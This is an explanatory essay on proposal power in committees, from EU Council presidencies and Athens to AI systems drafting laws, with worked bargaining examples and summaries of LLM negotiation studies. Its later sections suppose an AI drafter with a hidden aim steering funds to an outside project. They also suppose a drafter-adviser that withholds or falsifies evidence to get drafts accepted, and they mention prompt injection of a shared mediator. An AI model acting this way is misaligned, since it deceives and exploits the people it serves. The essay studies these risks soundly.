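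The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states negotiate laws, rotates its presidency every six months in an order that governments know years ahead. The country that holds the presidency chairs most of the meetings, decides how much time to spend on each proposal and drafts compromises.

A full rotation of the Council presidency takes thirteen and a half years. Ireland, which holds the presidency in the second half of 2026, last held it in the first half of 2013. So a minister may never chair the Council, even though every country gets the same number of turns over time.

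The two half-year turns aren't equally useful, since August is quiet and some decisions come up at a particular time of year. When the European Community had 12 members, a fixed order would have given each country the same half of the year every time. The treaties avoided this by swapping countries that were adjacent in the order for the second cycle. With 27 members, each country changes halves automatically because the number is odd.

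The presidency has only part of a proposer's power. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near monopoly on proposing laws, and the Council needs unanimity to amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes. The Council passes most laws by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. In most policy areas the European Parliament must also agree. Other governments also expect the country in the chair to act as a neutral mediator and not to push its own interests too openly.

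Even so, holding the presidency seems to give a country some extra influence. Thomson (2008), in *The Council Presidency in the European Union*, compared the outcomes of disputed EU laws with each government's position, as reported by experts close to the negotiations. Outcomes were closer to a government's position if it held the presidency when the Council adopted the law. Schalk, Torenvlied and colleagues (2007), in *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making*, likewise found that the presidency gives a country extra power at the voting stage. The two studies draw on the same set of expert interviews, so they aren't independent evidence.

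Negotiations on a law often last longer than six months, so the country that starts them may have to leave the final compromise to a successor. The advantage then goes to whichever country holds the chair at the end, much as the last proposer benefits in some models with an evolving default. A government therefore has reason to wait if it expects to chair the final meetings, and to hurry if its term is about to end.

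Aksoy (2010), in *Who gets what, when, and how revisited*, found that countries received larger shares of the EU budget when they held the presidency during budget negotiations. This evidence is more convincing than a comparison of committee members in Congress because the presidency rotates in a fixed order, so a government can't choose to hold it in a year when it expects to do well. But each country has few turns to compare, and large budget decisions fall in only some of them.

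No country holding the Council presidency comes close to taking everything, although in theory the current proposer can do so under majority rule when everyone knows the order of proposers in advance. The theorem assumes that the next proposer could also take everything, but a country taking over the presidency inherits the Commission's proposal and can't replace it with its own. Governments also prefer consensus even when a qualified majority would be enough, and each will need the others' help long after its six-month presidency ends.

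### A new chair every day in Athens

In the fourth century BC, Athens's Council of 500 prepared business for the Assembly, in which all citizens could vote. Each of the city's ten tribes supplied 50 councillors, chosen by lot. The tribes took turns serving as the Council's standing committee, each for a tenth of the year.

Every day, this committee chose one of its 50 members by lot to be its chairman. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, he held office for a night and a day and could not serve a second time. He kept the state seal and the keys to the temples that held the city's money and records. An ordinary year had 354 days, so about 71 per cent of councillors got a turn.

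The chairman originally also presided over the Council and the Assembly. By the early 370s BC, nine other councillors presided instead. The chairman drew them by lot, one from each tribe not then serving on the standing committee. This left very little time to bribe or threaten whoever would run a meeting.

Neither lottery chose a proposer in the bargaining models' sense, because the Council as a whole prepared the agenda and any citizen who attended the Assembly could propose a decree or an amendment. The chair ran the meeting and put proposals to the vote, so choosing the chair by lot limited what one person could do with control over procedure.

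The chair could do little alone, as a case from 406 BC shows. The Assembly wanted to try a group of generals, accused of failing to rescue sailors after a naval battle, with a single vote on all of them. Socrates, who was on the standing committee, refused to put the motion to a vote because he considered it illegal. Xenophon calls him the chairman that day in one work and only a committee member in another. The vote went ahead anyway, and the Athenians executed the six generals who had returned to the city.

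## AI systems as drafters

The theory of proposal power applies even if the proposer is not a person. In the committee of three, Ben accepts 30 units because that is what he can expect if the draft fails, whoever wrote it. If members have to vote on an AI system's draft without amending it, the system is the proposer, and its draft can secure the same advantage.

Who benefits depends on the system's aim. If it follows Ana's instructions faithfully, she keeps the advantage. If it has some other aim, because of how its developer trained it or because somebody tampered with it, part of the advantage serves that aim instead. Ana can rewrite the draft before she submits it, but only to correct the problems she notices.

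### AI in lawmaking

In 2023 the US representative Ted Lieu introduced the first congressional resolution written by ChatGPT, and lawmakers in Costa Rica used ChatGPT to draft a bill on regulating AI. Both cases were partly demonstrations, according to IE University's *AI to draft legislation*, but the governments of the United Arab Emirates and Albania have since begun to use AI for some drafting work.

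AI drafting is becoming routine in the US House of Representatives. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, summarises a Politico report on the office of lawyers who turn members' ideas into legal text. Congressional staff and outside groups now send the office bills written with Claude and ChatGPT. Someone who has advised the office said that its lawyers spend longer fixing these bills than they would spend writing them from scratch.

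*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found that by 2026, more than 15 per cent of British parliamentary motions and more than 9 per cent of Swedish ones contained at least one AI-generated paragraph. The minister Nick Thomas-Symonds told Parliament in a written answer, *Cabinet Office* (2026), that the British government uses AI mostly to check and criticise draft laws, and that a human drafter remains responsible for each one.

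AI can also influence a law before anyone drafts it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* that British officials used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours. How such a tool groups the responses affects which ideas reach the drafter.

The House of Commons office that helps MPs write private members' bills can use Microsoft's Copilot Chat, as can everyone with a parliamentary account. In another written answer, *Legislative Drafting* (2026), the MP Nick Smith said that nobody records whether or when they use it. Several of the 20 MPs picked at random in the ballot could therefore rely on the same AI system without anyone knowing.

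### One drafter behind several seats

Suppose each of five members is equally likely to propose. Ana, Ben, Clara and Dan all use the same AI system, and Eve writes her own drafts. Although the draw is fair, the system writes 80 per cent of the drafts on average. Over five separate decisions, there is a 33 per cent chance that it writes every draft. A rotation would guarantee Eve one turn in five, but the system would still write the drafts for the other four.

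This may not matter much if the system serves each member equally well, but the effects of even a harmless habit can accumulate. In the two-round game with δ = 0.9, a proposer in a committee of five gives two colleagues 18 units each and keeps 64. Any colleague would accept 18 units, so the proposer can pick any two. Suppose the system always picks the first two colleagues in alphabetical order, while Eve draws lots.

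| | Ana | Ben | Clara | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of proposing | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Expected share | 25.4 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 14.6 | 12.8 |

Ana expects almost twice as much as Eve, although nobody designed the system to favour her. If the four members used different systems with different biases, some of the biases might cancel out.

A system with its own aim could do more harm. As an extreme case, suppose it writes every draft to send as much money as possible to an outside project. Members submit whatever it writes but vote in their own interest. There is no last round, and δ is 0.9.

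The project has no vote, so the system's drafts need the support of three members. Ana, Ben, Clara and Dan never propose anything for themselves. If they reject a draft, they can expect only what others might offer for their votes later, and a later offer is worth less to them than the same offer now. The share needed to win their votes therefore falls to zero, as it does with a permanent proposer. The project gets all 100 units when the system writes the draft, and Eve keeps all 100 when she writes it. The table shows how the result depends on how many members use the system.

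| Members who use the system | Expected share of the outside project | Expected share of each member who writes her own drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 12.1 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 31.8 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 60 | 20 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | – |

Members who use the system expect none of the money in any row of the table. In a committee of three, a member with an 80 per cent chance of proposing expected only two thirds of the money, because her colleagues could still propose for themselves.

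Ana, Ben, Clara and Dan would lose just as much if each used a different system with its own outside project. Sharing a system matters because one project then gets an expected 80 units, instead of four projects getting an expected 20 each. If the committee drew between the two drafters instead of among the five seats, the project's expected share would fall to 50, but the other 50 would go to Eve. The four members can protect themselves only by checking and rewriting their drafts.

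### How much AI systems differ

Giving each committee seat a different AI system would add little independence if the systems produced similar drafts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined how more than 70 language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, answered open-ended questions. Different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 language models with people who had answered the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. It scored pairs of answers for similarity, with identical texts scoring 1. Two answers from the same model averaged 0.86, answers from two different models 0.75, and answers from two people 0.66. By this measure, switching between models closed about half of the gap in variety between a single model and people.

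Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much such scores show, because answers to the same question look alike even when they express different ideas. In their data, between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still counted as similar by the original study's threshold. But they also found a strong tendency toward one idea. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river.

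Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably made the answers more varied. Members who share a system might therefore get more independent drafts by giving it different instructions. None of these studies covered laws, so it is unclear how similar the systems' bills would be.

Language models differ more clearly in how they bargain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which an AI buyer and an AI seller took turns proposing a quantity and a payment. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. Stronger models have come out since. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got on average 40 per cent of the joint profit with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's.

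Equal turns may not lead to equal shares if members use different AI systems. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35 per cent, compared with 52 per cent when the two swapped roles.

### Advice from the drafter

Members may also ask an AI system whether to accept a draft. If the same system wrote the draft, the drafter controls part of what the voters know. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) extends the setter model to a proposer who can influence what the voter knows. The voter is unsure which policy would suit her, and the proposer decides what evidence to produce about it but can't falsify the result.

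Suppose the current budget is 20 and the setter wants 90. The deciding voter's best budget is either 50 or 0, and she thinks both are equally likely. If her loss is the square of the distance from her best budget, she votes as if that budget were the average, 25. The most she will accept is therefore 2 × 25 − 20, or 30.

Now suppose the setter first publishes a study that shows which figure is right. If the figure is 50, the voter will accept 80. If it is 0, she will refuse any increase, and the budget stays at 20. The average budget rises from 30 to 50. The voter gains nothing from this accurate information, because 80 is as far from 50 as 20 is.

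Kim and colleagues show that, with squared losses, the proposer does best to say nothing if the voter's best policy is certain to lie on the proposer's side of the current policy. An adviser who also writes the drafts therefore has reasons to choose carefully which questions to investigate.

False advice could do more damage. Ben asks for 30 units because he has a one-in-three chance of proposing next. If the drafter convinced him that he had no chance, he would accept an offer of zero units.

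Ben could ask a different AI system for a second opinion, but both might make the same mistakes. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six language models the text of 15 changes to Romanian law and asked them to write the official justification for each. Another AI system scored how close the answers were to the real justifications. The top three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, scored 4.63 to 4.64 out of 5. But all six invented plausible reasons for politically unusual proposals. Lucau and Voicu warn that an AI system used as a check can miss the most common errors if it learned from similar data.

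### Whether AI proposers find the votes they need

In three-round games, students often failed to identify the colleague who would accept the smallest share in return for a vote, so an AI drafter that reasoned further ahead could come closer to the shares the theory predicts. There is little evidence on whether current systems do. According to *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), researchers have studied language models extensively in two-player games but have hardly looked at how they form coalitions.

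The closest test is in Fuad Ali's *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026). In each game, the same AI model bargained for three groups, with instructions to do as well as possible for whichever group it was representing. The requester publicly asked for one of the plans, the proposer then picked a single plan for the vote, and all three representatives voted on it. If anyone voted no, every group got its fallback. The table shows the plans in one game.

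| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| The plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| The plan proposed | 77 | 33 | 71 |

The requester voted against the proposed plan, which would have lost its group 9 points. The proposer's group got 41 points, although it could have had 57.

Ali ran 60 bargaining games with the model Qwen3-Next-80B. Each game had two versions, which differed only in whether the proposer saw how many groups each plan would benefit. Both versions reminded the proposer that it needed all three votes. Showing these counts raised mutually beneficial agreements from 6 to 31 out of 60, an increase of 42 percentage points (95 per cent interval 19 to 59).

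The proposer could have worked out everything in the numbers from the payoffs. Even with the numbers, it did only about as well as choosing at random, which would have picked a plan that benefited everyone half the time, because two of the four plans did. If it had always proposed the requested plan, all 60 votes would have been on a plan that helped all three groups.

In an earlier experiment, Ali compared voting rules using GPT-4.1 in 12 games with conflicting interests, each played in two versions. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 proposals passed, and all 15 made one group worse off. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. As with the students, unanimity protected the third member but led to more failed votes. Here, though, the votes failed mainly because the proposer rarely offered the compromise that all three could have accepted.

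Ali also helped GPT-4.1 find coalitions, for example by telling it how many groups would gain from each plan and instructing it to assume that members vote for gains and against losses. Even with the most help, the model picked the most profitable plan that could pass in only 30 of 36 cases.

These games had one vote and no later proposer, so they can't show whether an AI system would recognise a member who would accept a small share because somebody else proposes next. The best models available by late 2026 were well ahead of both models in these games, and may make fewer such mistakes.

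The AI voters followed the theory more closely than the proposers did. In the 60 games with Qwen, they accepted all 37 proposals that benefited everyone, and the member who stood to lose rejected each of the other 83. Human voters often refuse a gain that is smaller than an equal share, which seems to be a large part of why human proposers don't claim more. If members let AI systems vote for them, or follow AI advice to accept any gain, proposers could keep more. However, Ali's voters had instructions to maximise their payoffs and saw the relevant comparison, and other instructions could lead to different votes.

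Weaker AI systems may accept even less than the theory predicts. Liang and Xu found that 19 per cent of negotiations between the least capable models ended in a deal that lost money for one side, although the models had instructions to refuse such deals. The most capable models never accepted such a deal when bargaining with copies of themselves, and only 3 of 1,440 negotiations between different companies' best models ended in one.

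### A mediator instead of a proposer

A group could also tell an AI drafter to represent everyone. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this by using gpt-4o-mini to simulate members of six Swiss parties, each based on a real lawmaker's votes and speeches up to 2023. A newer model, gpt-5.6-luna, then drafted party statements on 12 proposals that went to a popular vote.

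The mediator wrote four drafts at a time, and the simulated lawmakers rated how well each reflected their views. The mediator then received comments on the best-rated draft and wrote four more, for five rounds in total. Gudiño-Rosero grouped each party's lawmakers into factions by their voting records and counted how many factions felt well represented. By this measure, the mediator's text clearly did better than the party's own press release in 47 of 62 cases.

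He also compared one central mediator with two ways of spreading the work:

- With a separate mediator for each faction and a central one to combine their drafts, results improved for two parties and got worse for the others.
- With every lawmaker writing a draft and the group choosing the best-rated one, results were worse for all three parties tested.

More drafters therefore didn't reliably produce a more representative text. But the central mediator had no stake in the outcome, and the lawmakers rated its drafts without taking a binding vote. The experiment shows how well an AI system can summarise a group when that is its task, but it provides little evidence about a drafter that gains from favouring some members.

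The simulated lawmakers' ratings of press releases matched ratings based on the real lawmakers' later speeches fairly well for the Social Democrats (a correlation of 0.68) but poorly for the conservative Swiss People's Party (0.22). A mediator that relies on such ratings could misrepresent some parties more than others.

A shared mediator also gives members a new way to cheat. Gudiño-Rosero studied prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text an AI system reads. A member could use it to make the mediator amplify her views or leave out a rival's. Drawing the proposer by lot would not prevent this if every proposer used the same mediator.

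### Who speaks or proposes first

Who proposed first made little difference in Liang and Xu's negotiations. Buyers got 54.1 per cent of the joint profit when they proposed first and 52.8 per cent when the seller did. For the same levels of patience, the standard theory of alternating offers would predict a gap of about 8 points if both sides had full information and no deadline. The level of patience each side was given in its instructions mattered much more. But with two parties, each needs the other's agreement, so the first proposer can't leave anyone out the way a proposer can under majority rule.

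*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) varied the speaking order of one stronger and two weaker language models, which discussed exam questions and then decided by majority vote. When the stronger model spoke first instead of last, it had more influence and the group gave more correct answers. The study used only these two fixed orders.

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) covers all six speaking orders for three AI debaters: a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral one. In the early rounds, all three took more right-leaning positions when the Republican spoke first and leaned left when the Democrat did. The difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks.

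Speaking first can also be a disadvantage. In *CalBench* (2026), AI systems arranged meetings for people with private calendars. The system that spoke first scored about 25 per cent worse on a measure of privacy loss, while the effect on schedule quality was much smaller.

### Comparing fixed, rotating and random AI proposers

None of these experiments compares a fixed, a rotating and a randomly drawn AI proposer. A direct test could have three AI members divide 100 units by majority vote under a closed rule, with a 10 per cent chance after each failed vote that bargaining ends and everyone gets nothing. This corresponds to a δ of 0.9. The test would need four versions:

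| Who proposes after a failed vote | When members learn this | First proposer's predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| The same member | At the start | 100 |
| The next member in a fixed order | At the start | 100 |
| Any member, by equal draw | After the vote | 70 |
| Any member, by equal draw | Before the vote | 100 |

The last two versions use the same odds, so a difference between them would show that AI members can use advance information about the next proposer. Researchers should also record which members the proposer offers a share to, since a proposer who understands the rotation would seek the vote of the member who is not next in line. Researchers should shuffle the members' names and the order of the list, so that a habit of picking the first name isn't mistaken for strategy.

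Researchers could test the effect of shared drafters by running each version of the three-seat game twice, once with a separate AI system for each seat and once with the same system for two of the seats. A similar test could have the parties bargain over a text instead of money. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) had AI systems play Flemish parties negotiating a coalition agreement, and traced each clause back to a party and its manifesto. Researchers could use the same method to measure how much more of an agreement comes from the party that writes the first draft. Some of the games should include human voters, who may reject unequal proposals that AI voters would accept.
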